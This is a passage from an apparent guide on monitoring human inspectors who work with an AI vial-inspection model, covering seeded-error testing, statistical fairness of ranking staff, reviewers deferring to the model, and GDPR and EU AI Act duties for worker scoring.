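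Withdrawing the tool is the right response if people make better decisions without it, or if the firm can't establish which decisions were affected. The firm then needs enough staff and time to return to unaided work at short notice. If it has let both staffing and people's unaided skills decline, withdrawal may stop production, and managers will be tempted to keep a faulty model running.

### Fairness and privacy

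Competent people can easily look bad in monitoring data. Suppose ten inspectors all have a true catch rate of 80% and each sees 20 seeded errors. In about six rounds out of ten, at least one inspector will catch 13 or fewer (65% or less). A manager who ranks the team and disciplines the person at the bottom would often be punishing bad luck. Even when catch rates really differ, the comparison can be unfair if one inspector works nights or gets the difficult products.

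Monitoring may also change how people use an AI's advice. Allan Tucker, another professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that an expert who may have to defend overruling an AI could find it less risky to agree. If a firm examines only overrides, it will teach its reviewers to accept the model's outputs. It should therefore examine accepted outputs as well, and treat a reasonable override as good work even when the model was right.

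The firm should tell operators that it seeds errors, what it records and who can see the results, but not which cases are seeded. Operators should be able to see their own figures and challenge a reference answer. In the EU, results that identify a person are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The firm needs a lawful basis and a defined purpose for collecting them, and may keep them only as long as that purpose requires. National labour law may also give staff representatives a say in the monitoring. Managers can do most of their work with group results, so access to individual figures can be limited to the people responsible for training and qualification.

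Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so the Act's high-risk duties may also apply, depending on how the firm produces operator scores. A control chart that counts missed vials by a fixed formula would probably not qualify as AI. A machine-learning tool that rates reviewers from their clicks, review times and eye movements would probably be high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile individuals. Scoring a person's work is likely to be profiling.

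According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the firm using such a tool would have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the tool's performance and keep logs. The Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A formal assessment of the effects on fundamental rights is mandatory mainly for public bodies and private providers of public services, so a private drug manufacturer would probably not need one for this purpose.

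The vial model's purpose is to inspect vials, which does not make it high-risk under Annex III. If the firm scores inspectors by how often they agree with the model's marks, it is arguably using the model to evaluate workers, which could make the model high-risk. Scoring inspectors against vials of known condition avoids that legal question and is fairer, because they don't lose points for correcting the model.
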